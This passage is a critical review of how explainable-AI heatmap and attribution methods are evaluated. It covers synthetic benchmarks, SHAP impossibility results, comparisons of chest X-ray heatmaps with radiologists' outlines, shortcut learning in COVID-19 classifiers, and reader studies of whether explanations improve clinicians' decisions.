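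Another benchmark could score the same heatmap differently. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's correct importance by intervening on the model's inputs. By that definition, X2 would presumably be important, since changing it alone changes the output. A claim that a method performs well against "ground truth" therefore means little without a definition of that truth.

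Such results also may not carry over well to large models. The convolutional network in *XAI-TRIS* had only four convolutional blocks, each with 4 to 32 filters. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may not reflect real conditions and could lead people to reject a method that is fit for its purpose. Haufe and colleagues likewise say that synthetic data can provide only "partial validation". A failure on a small problem disproves the claim that a method always identifies informative features, but it cannot show how often the method fails on a large image network or a language model.

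In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to real conditions by adding watermarks to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In a second, half of each animal's photographs had it, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. On this measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

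Five heatmap methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The methods may have highlighted the watermark mainly because it was visually prominent.

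Some of this highlighting may still have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on pictures where the watermark was more common on dogs, so the watermark probably affected their outputs too. The result weakens the evidence from the copyright-tag heatmap in the horse case, since one of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings as in that case. But it does not undermine the conclusion of Lapuschkin and colleagues, which also rested on editing the pictures.

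### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should formally state the problem a method is meant to solve before calling its explanations correct. Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, they criticise researchers for designing methods before defining the problem. For instance, the paper that introduced LIME did not define which features would be correct to highlight, so LIME's procedure became the definition of importance.

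They propose finding out what users need to know, turning those needs into formal requirements, and only then designing and testing methods. A developer may want a list of every input the model uses so they can delete the rest, whereas a doctor may want to know whether the model relies on features with no biological relevance. In Example A, the developer's list should include X2. The doctor would also need to know that X2 only corrects X1, so no single score for X2 can meet both needs.

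This is a convincing argument for stating the question, but it doesn't show that methods which credit suppressors are wrong. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that an attribution may rightly describe the model instead of the data. They compare two versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The interventional version ignores the known features, while the observational version uses values that tend to occur with them.

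The difference is clearest for a feature the model does not receive. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it is correlated with inputs the model used. The observational score is misleading about the model's calculations, but it could help reveal that a model relies indirectly on an attribute its developers excluded.

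They then tested the two versions on different goals. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they chose features by the interventional scores. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is the change caused by setting it to its average. In the other test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational scores found more of the 40 genes, which supports using them to choose genes for further experiments.

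Chen and colleagues conclude that describing the model is the right goal for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting where people use it, making it harder to judge the model's effects on real populations. The objection matters for audits and medical decisions, but less for an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

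The observational version does not solve the suppressor problem either. In the case worked out above, it gives X1 a score of about 0.09 and X2 a score of about 0.46, so X2 still gets most of the credit. This "true to the data" version follows the correlations between inputs, and X2 is strongly correlated with X1, but it does not test whether X2 is related to the target. A paper that says its explanations reflect the data therefore still has to specify which relationship in the data they reflect.

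### A limit on what SHAP scores can show about a model

An attribution meant to describe only the model can also fail to answer practical questions about it, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's income would raise or lower a loan model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some popular methods cannot reliably answer such questions for complex models.

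Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores φ for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φp = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

It is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

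A user cannot always tell from a feature's score whether raising the feature slightly will increase or decrease the model's output. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so that completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). The model could be f(x) = x, or it could be f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 3 − 2x after that. Both versions output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so both get a score of +1. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the output of the first and decreases the output of the second.

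The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of a model near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", and applies any rule h to the scores. Sensitivity, Sens(h), is the probability that the rule correctly answers "falling" for the falling model on which it does worst. Specificity, Spec(h), is the same for "rising" and the rising models. Then

Spec(h) ≤ 1 − Sens(h)

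Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than random guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. A set containing only linear models does not, so the theorem does not apply to Example A.

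The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on images. The image tests were harsh because they changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel seldom matters much and is seldom what users ask about.

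These results cast doubt on some published conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Shapley values near zero do not establish this, although it may be true. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem.

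The theorem leaves several ways of learning about a model. Common attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, researchers can alter the input many times and run the model on each version. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

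1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The number of trials needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 trials would give a chance of over 90%. Removing the whole mark at once, as in the horse case, takes far fewer trials.

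## Chest X-ray heatmaps compared with radiologists' markings

Researchers choose which pixels carry information about the label when they make artificial images, but not when they use real X-rays. Many medical papers therefore compare heatmaps with an expert's view of where the disease is. In a careful comparison of this kind, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps generally matched radiologists' outlines less well than a second group's outlines did. This is good evidence about how well heatmaps locate disease, but much weaker evidence about how well they explain the network.

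### Outlines, overlap and hits

Saporta and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The ten conditions included enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs, lung lesions and "support devices" such as pacemakers and breathing tubes.

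Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the conditions on a test set of 668 X-rays, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same conditions independently, and their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. Without this benchmark, a low heatmap score would be hard to interpret, because radiologists also disagree with each other.

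The main measure was intersection over union:

area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

A heatmap has no outline, so the researchers used a standard algorithm to choose a cut-off between high and low scores and counted everything above it as highlighted. Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 100 squares of a grid, the highlighted area covers 150, and 50 squares are in both. Together they cover 200 squares, so the overlap is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

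The second measure, the hit rate, is more lenient. It is the share of X-rays on which the heatmap's highest-valued pixel falls inside the reference outline. For the human benchmark, the three radiologists each marked the one point that best represented the condition.

The researchers made choices that favored the heatmaps. They scored location only on X-rays where the condition was present. For the overlap measure, they blurred the speckled maps from three of the methods, using a separate set of X-rays to choose the amount of blur. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, so they used this combination for the main comparison with the radiologists.

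| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten conditions | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Conditions where it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Conditions where it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

These percentages are relative to the radiologists' scores. If the radiologists had an overlap of 0.50, for example, a result 24% worse would be 0.38.

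### Where Grad-CAM did worst

Lung lesions had the largest overlap gap (95% confidence interval 59.1% to 87.5%), although the test set contained few of them. Grad-CAM did worse on small conditions and on those with long or irregular shapes. The increase in size from the smallest outline of a condition to the largest was associated with an increase in overlap of about 0.57. The number of separate patches had no clear effect.

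Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is responsible. Software stretches its 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray that is usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is roughly 143 pixels across. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell has an overlap of only 0.25. A hit requires only that the map's highest pixel fall inside the outline, yet the gap in hit rate for lung lesions was still 65.9%. Coarseness may not be the whole explanation, although a coarse grid can also put the highest pixel just outside a very small outline.

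Grad-CAM outscored the radiologists only on atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of a lung. For consolidation, its overlap was 128.1% higher than theirs. This is probably because the two groups of radiologists drew consolidation's blurry edges differently, which lowered the human benchmark, and not because a 14-by-14 grid locates it better than trained radiologists do. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists use discretion in drawing boundaries and that their training varies between institutions and countries. Even for enlarged hearts, where the second group came closest to the reference, the overlap was only 0.72.

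### What a mismatch can mean

The results for support devices can be interpreted in several ways. The network recognised these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but the heatmap's highest pixel fell inside the outline on only 35.5% of the X-rays, compared with over 90% for the radiologists' points.

The network may have used evidence outside the radiologists' outlines. The radiologists' instructions were to outline implanted or invasive devices and ignore heart-monitor wires. Very ill patients often have both, so a network could learn to predict a breathing tube from the wires. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the wires and count as a miss. A network can also use a region outside the outline to correct its interpretation of the region inside, as with a suppressor variable.

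The heatmap may also be wrong about which part of the image the network used. Tubes are thin and Grad-CAM's cells are wide, so the highest pixel could fall beside a tube even if the network used only the tube.

The expert markings may also be incomplete, because an outline around a visible abnormality is a poor record of evidence that comes from a missing pattern. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists use such evidence too. For instance, radiologists detect a collapsed lung partly from the lack of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest, and they rule out fluid when its usual pattern is missing.

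Saporta and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell from a poor location score whether the network or the heatmap method is at fault. Their "nightmare scenario" is that a bad heatmap method leads people to reject a network that uses the right part of the image. Experiments on the network could separate the two possibilities. For example, if erasing the monitor wires lowered the network's score for a support device and erasing the tube did not, the heatmap over the wires would be correct. Comparing the heatmap with outlines from any number of radiologists cannot establish this.

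Harvard Medical School's news article on the study, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, describes the study as measuring the "validity" of heatmap methods by how accurately they identified diseases. That description is fair if heatmaps are meant to find disease, but not if they are meant to explain the network.

### Why one match is weak evidence

A match between a heatmap and a radiologist's markings is just as ambiguous. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs appear in similar places on most frontal X-rays, so a method that highlighted the middle of every image would often match the markings for these conditions without using any information about the network.

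Some invented numbers show how little one agreement proves. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a method is faithful or that it is biased towards the centre. Faithful heatmaps agree with experts on 80% of X-rays and centre-biased ones on 60%. After one agreement, the probability that the method is faithful is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

The reader has moved only from 50% to 57%. A single disagreement would count for more, lowering the probability to 33%.

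Agreement on many X-rays is much better evidence. The centre-biased method would be expected to agree with the experts on about 60 of 100 X-rays, so it would be a very unlikely explanation if 80 heatmaps agreed. But a reader can only draw this conclusion if someone has measured the 60% rate, for example by scoring one fixed central heatmap on the same X-rays. A human benchmark measures how well specialists do, so it does not show how well a method could do by accident.

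The 80% figure also depends on the network relying on the disease, which is often what the heatmap is meant to establish. Suppose there is an even chance that the network relies on a shortcut, and that faithful heatmaps of a shortcut match experts' markings only 10% of the time. Faithful heatmaps then match on 45% of X-rays overall, less often than centre-biased ones. One match would lower the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 43%.

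*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied two heatmap methods to one network's correct COVID-19 predictions. The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. Finer maps based on gradients highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could reasonably have concluded that the network relied on clinically relevant areas. The finer maps give a reason to test whether it also used features such as the wires, though they do not prove that it did.

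In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that heatmaps highlighted areas radiologists had considered potentially important for COVID-19. They also found signs of bias in their dataset. Their system used one network to pick out the lungs and another to classify the image, which presumably made the highlighted areas likely to be in the lungs. The match could still indicate which parts of the lungs influenced the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier had learned to recognise the disease.

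### How medical papers check their heatmaps

Dental researchers often check whether a heatmap looks right, but seldom check whether it is faithful to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026, more than half of which used Grad-CAM.

| How the studies evaluated explanations | Studies (of 61) | Share |
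|---|---|---|
| Mainly by qualitative assessment | 27 | 44.3% |
| Mainly by expert or clinician review | 12 | 19.7% |
| Mainly by formal comparison with marked regions | 6 | 9.8% |
| Any check of location or anatomical plausibility, however informal | 56 | 91.8% |
| Any test of faithfulness | 0 | 0% |

The last two rows overlap with the others because a study could include more than one check. Most of the 56 location checks were informal, and 33 of the 61 studies reported no formal clinician review of the explanations.

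The reviewers found no faithfulness tests among the 61 studies, but that count depends partly on how they defined such a test. They list two studies that evaluated explanations by ablation, which is a removal test if the researchers remove the highlighted inputs. Even if both studies qualified, the other 59 would have no faithfulness test.

Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about brain imaging, though with less exact evidence. Their review of 47 studies, *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, found that researchers paid more attention to accuracy than to whether explanations were authentic or useful. It also noted a shortage of ground truth for explanations.

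*PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network of the same name that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, such as normal, obstructive disease and changes to the chest wall. The network classified 89.23% of 1,347 test images correctly. Clinicians then reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. They judged that 95% matched the expected abnormal region completely or partially, and gave the heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 heatmaps came from correctly classified images, so the review left out the images that the network misclassified.

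The review left out the roughly 145 test images that the network got wrong, so it cannot show whether the heatmaps look worse when the network is wrong. A doctor would need that difference to catch a mistake from a heatmap. If heatmaps for the errors would also have scored about 4.4, a plausible heatmap would be no reason to trust a prediction. The 95% figure is also hard to compare with an overlap score because it combines complete and partial matches.

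The clinicians saw signs in 9% of the heatmaps that the network was responding to artefacts, meaning image features unrelated to the patient's body. Since 95% of the 100 heatmaps matched the expected region, at least four must have both matched it and shown signs of artefacts. For those images, the match did not rule out a shortcut. Wu and colleagues did not report removing the artefacts to see whether the predictions changed.

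Their conclusions about the heatmaps are fairly modest. They describe Grad-CAM as coarse localisation and say the plausibility review does not replace a full clinical assessment. But they also introduce the heatmaps as highlighting the regions that contributed strongly to each prediction. The clinicians' ratings do not test this claim about faithfulness.

### When disagreement exposes a shortcut

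If a paper claims that its heatmaps show doctors where a disease is, comparing them with radiologists' outlines tests that claim directly. Many companies that sell chest X-ray software use heatmap methods to display the location of disease. The results of Saporta and colleagues give serious reason to doubt those displays for small lesions, regardless of what the network was computing. Testing whether heatmaps improve doctors' diagnoses requires separate experiments with doctors.

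Disagreement with experts can also reveal a faulty network if researchers investigate it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the design of several published COVID-19 classifiers. The positive X-rays in their first dataset came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital system. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the label. In a news article from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), Janizek explains that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

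The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. This drop also happened with simpler networks, and when the test counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. These checks made a shortcut the most likely explanation before anyone looked at a heatmap, but they did not show what the shortcut was.

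The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, and the style of the letters differed between the two sources. A paper that showed only the heatmaps highlighting the lungs could have made the same networks look medically sensible.

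DeGrave and colleagues then looked for differences between the sources by training generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and vice versa. The altered X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, which is medically reasonable, but often also had different letters and borders. The classifiers usually classified the altered X-rays differently, which shows that the alterations included features that affected the classification. It doesn't show which features did, because several things changed at once.

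The strongest evidence came from editing single features. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays, markers from positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and markers from negative ones lowered them. Because pasting anything into a picture could change a network's output, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, as expected if the networks were using differences in patient positioning.

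These experiments establish that the networks used the markers, and they support the claim about positioning. DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but this is less certain. They infer it from the half of the performance that was lost in new hospitals and from evidence that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, could still work there. They did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

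The researchers needed medical knowledge to recognize which highlighted areas were suspicious. But as in the horse case, the heatmaps only gave them the idea for the experiments, and the evidence for the claim about the markers comes from the edited pictures.

### Should heatmaps aim to look plausible?

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against designing explanations to match what experts expect. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it uses "plausibility" to mean the similarity between a machine's explanation and a human one.

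Their first argument builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations. Researchers may produce such explanations if they adjust a method until its heatmaps resemble experts' outlines without also testing faithfulness. After that adjustment, agreement with experts is also almost no evidence of faithfulness, since the method would agree with them regardless of what the model did.

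Jin and colleagues then consider a method that is already faithful. Making its explanations more plausible while keeping them faithful would require changing the model so that it reasons more like a person. This could make the model less accurate or prevent it from using a real pattern that doctors do not yet know about. But these drawbacks are not inevitable. Making the COVID-19 classifiers rely on the lungs instead of the left-right markers would probably have helped them work better in new hospitals.

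Their third argument concerns trust. A sensible explanation from a person usually suggests a sensible decision. This doesn't hold for a method built to produce plausible explanations for every prediction, because it produces them for wrong predictions too. Users will trust the model too much unless they notice this, in which case they may stop trusting it even when it is right.

Jin and colleagues also doubt that plausibility makes a model easier to understand. In an earlier study by the group, neurosurgeons used heatmaps while grading brain tumours from scans. The surgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some important areas to ones that included unexpected areas, which they found confusing. But even a plausible heatmap shows only a location. The surgeon has to guess which feature of that location mattered and why it suggests a high-grade tumour. Jin and colleagues prefer explanations that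 describe the feature, even when its importance is surprising.

Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, include plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have in their review of metrics, because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Jin and colleagues agree that familiar explanations are easier to interpret, so their claim that optimising for plausibility is "always ineffective" at making models understandable seems too strong. If two explanations are equally faithful, choosing the more familiar one could help the reader. Greater acceptance is a weaker reason to value plausibility, since it is a benefit only when the model's answer should be accepted.

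Jin and colleagues do see a use for comparisons with experts. Researchers can measure whether heatmaps are more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong, instead of whether they are plausible on average. A high correlation between plausibility and correctness would help users spot errors. Wu and colleagues could have estimated this correlation by having clinicians also rate heatmaps from PulmoX-Net's errors, ideally without telling them which predictions were correct.

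Such a correlation would not prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would show a perfect correlation. Jin and colleagues therefore ask for a separate test of whether the explanation truthfully reflects the model's decision process. They also recommend reporting overlap with experts' outlines as a measure of how well the model locates things, not how well a method explains the model.

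## Studies of whether heatmaps improve readers' decisions

Only studies of doctors' decisions can show whether a heatmap helps them, since comparing it with radiologists' markings can only show whether it highlights the disease. Such studies are uncommon, and they often change more than whether doctors see a heatmap. Doctors who are given one may also see the model's answer or look at the same scan a second time, and either could improve their decisions.

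### A lung cancer study in which accuracy rose

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to separate CT images of patients with and without lung cancer. Three radiologists then read 912 images twice, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. The paper attributes both changes to the heatmaps.

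All the radiologists read the images without heatmaps first, and the paper reports no gap between the readings and no comparison group that read the images twice without heatmaps. Radiologists who see an image again may remember it or notice something they missed. They may also work faster with practice, so one would expect roughly the same fall in reading time even if the heatmaps did nothing. A gap of several weeks would have weakened their memory of the images, and having half the radiologists start with the heatmaps would have balanced the effects of practice.

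The paper also doesn't state whether the radiologists saw the network's prediction beside the heatmap. If they did, they could have improved by copying it. The network made 7 errors on a test set of 912 images, probably the same images the radiologists read, so copying every prediction would have given them about 99.2% accuracy and most of the reported gain. Hiding the prediction might not have prevented copying. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "cancer" may be almost blank when the network predicts no cancer, so a radiologist could infer the prediction from the heatmap.

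The study's 912 images came from only 24 patients. Each patient contributed about 38 images, all with the same label. If the accuracies are averages over the three radiologists, they each got about 29 more images right on average in the second reading. Changing their minds about a single patient could have produced the whole gain. The heatmaps may have helped, but the study cannot separate their effect from these other causes.

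### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A study that isolates the effect of an explanation needs three conditions: people working alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see both the prediction and the explanation. Comparing the first two conditions gives the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two gives the effect of adding the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines an explanation's "behavioral value" as the average difference in accuracy with and without it.

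Researchers can assign each person to one condition at random, or have each person work in all three in random order on different cases. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used the three conditions with six ophthalmologists looking for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Three of the six were authors of the paper, so they may have expected a particular condition to do best.

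The cases must also include some that the model gets wrong. A person's accuracy with AI help is

p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is how often the person accepts a right answer, and r is how often the person gives the right answer when the model is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to accept whatever the model answers, raising a from 80% to 90% and lowering r from 50% to 20%.

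| Condition (invented numbers) | Accuracy if the model is right on 95% of cases | Accuracy if the model is right on 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| Prediction and explanation | 86.5% | 62.0% |

The same explanation improves decisions by 8 points with the better model and worsens them by 6 points with the worse one. A study of a nearly perfect network, like the one in the lung cancer paper, would show only the improvement. Reporting a and r separately avoids this problem.

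Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with a model that was right on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Each participant read three examinations and received first a heatmap and then the model's diagnosis. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong or when students read examinations that showed an injury or disease, which are the cases in which a doctor most needs help. The fixed order makes the heatmap's own effect hard to isolate.

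### Two recent studies that found a benefit

In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first round they saw the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named a visual characteristic of the lesion and outlined where it appeared. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

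The dermatologists saw the model's prediction in both rounds, so the prediction alone can't explain their improvement. The researchers also didn't tell them that the images were the same. But the explanations always came in the second round, so practice or closer attention may account for part of the gain, which was less than half an image per dermatologist. Among the 25 who took part on site, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant. The study provides reasonable evidence of a small benefit from explanations that use dermatologists' own vocabulary, but little evidence about Grad-CAM heatmaps, which have no words.

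Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, came closer to the ideal design. They randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20 and gave each person ten visual puzzles. Four groups had AI help, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the model's probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference. With 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The groups also received predictions from different models, which makes the effect of the explanations harder to isolate.

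The written explanations did help in another experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The group that saw a prediction and a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for the group that saw only the prediction. The group with explanations accepted more of the model's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), though still less than half. The explanations therefore did more than persuade people to agree. They probably helped because people can check a written argument against the question, whereas a heatmap over a puzzle contains no argument to check.

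### Whether people can spot a faulty model

Developers also use heatmaps to decide whether a model is fit for use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps made by one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale.

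Participants judged five models, one of which was normal. For the others, the researchers had reset the last layer, shuffled the training labels, tested the model on breeds missing from its training data, or trained it on pictures in which each breed always had the same background. Participants rejected the first three faulty models, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which anyone familiar with dogs could see without a heatmap.

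The model trained on fixed backgrounds was a better test of the heatmaps because the test pictures had the same backgrounds. Its labels were therefore presumably mostly right, so readers would have seen little sign of a problem from the labels alone.

| Heatmap method | Average rating, normal model | Average rating, model trained on fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
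| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly above the normal one. With the other two methods, they tended not to recommend the faulty model, but some still did. Most had noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. In a separate test on a network that distinguished birds from dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the misleading backgrounds. People can therefore fail to act on a fault even when a heatmap shows it.

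Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. That is somewhat too strong for Gradient and SmoothGrad, where ratings dropped. But the heatmaps may not have caused all of that drop, because seeing every pug on a highway could also make a participant suspicious. The study had no group without heatmaps, so the evidence that participants relied on the labels comes from the reasons they gave. The researchers also warn that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

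### What evaluations with clinicians measure

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models.

| Outcome | Studies that assessed it (of 51) | Studies that measured it directly | Share of direct measurements that were positive |
|---|---|---|---|
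| Understanding | 41 (80%) | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 36 (71%) | 33 | 73% |
| Decisions or accuracy | 36 (71%) | 34 | 68% |
| Preference between explanations | 28 (55%) | 18 | 78% |
| Clinical usefulness | 23 (45%) | 22 | 91% |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong AI advice | 11 (22%) | 6 | 33% |

Researchers measured decisions about as often as trust, but the 68% for decisions probably overstates how often explanations helped. For example, Ud Din and colleagues cite as positive a study by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% without AI and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The surgeons scored 87.7% with the prediction alone, so the heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% got worse.

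The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency doctors saw an accurate model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work but did not change their diagnoses.

A larger experiment, which the review discusses but excludes from its counts, covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The experiment used hand-designed heatmaps, so it tested how radiologists respond to highlighted areas rather than any particular explanation method.

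### Trust, usefulness and faithfulness

Higher trust in a model is desirable only if the model's accuracy justifies it. In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning. That change was sensible because the model was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations, but it would have counted as a failure in a study that used trust as a measure of success.

Confidence can also rise while decisions stay the same. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times, with more information each time.

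| Information available | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle only | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| Model's prediction added | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| Explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's answers, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve the answers. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues found a similar pattern among dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Explanations raised the dermatologists' trust and confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly higher than with predictions alone. Like plausibility ratings, trust ratings would be more informative if researchers reported them separately for right and wrong predictions.

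Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. In the 2025 melanoma study, one part of the network's output layer predicted the diagnosis and another predicted the visual characteristics used in the explanation. Pointing out a real characteristic of a melanoma can help a dermatologist even if the network's diagnosis did not depend on it, and the reader study did not test whether it did.

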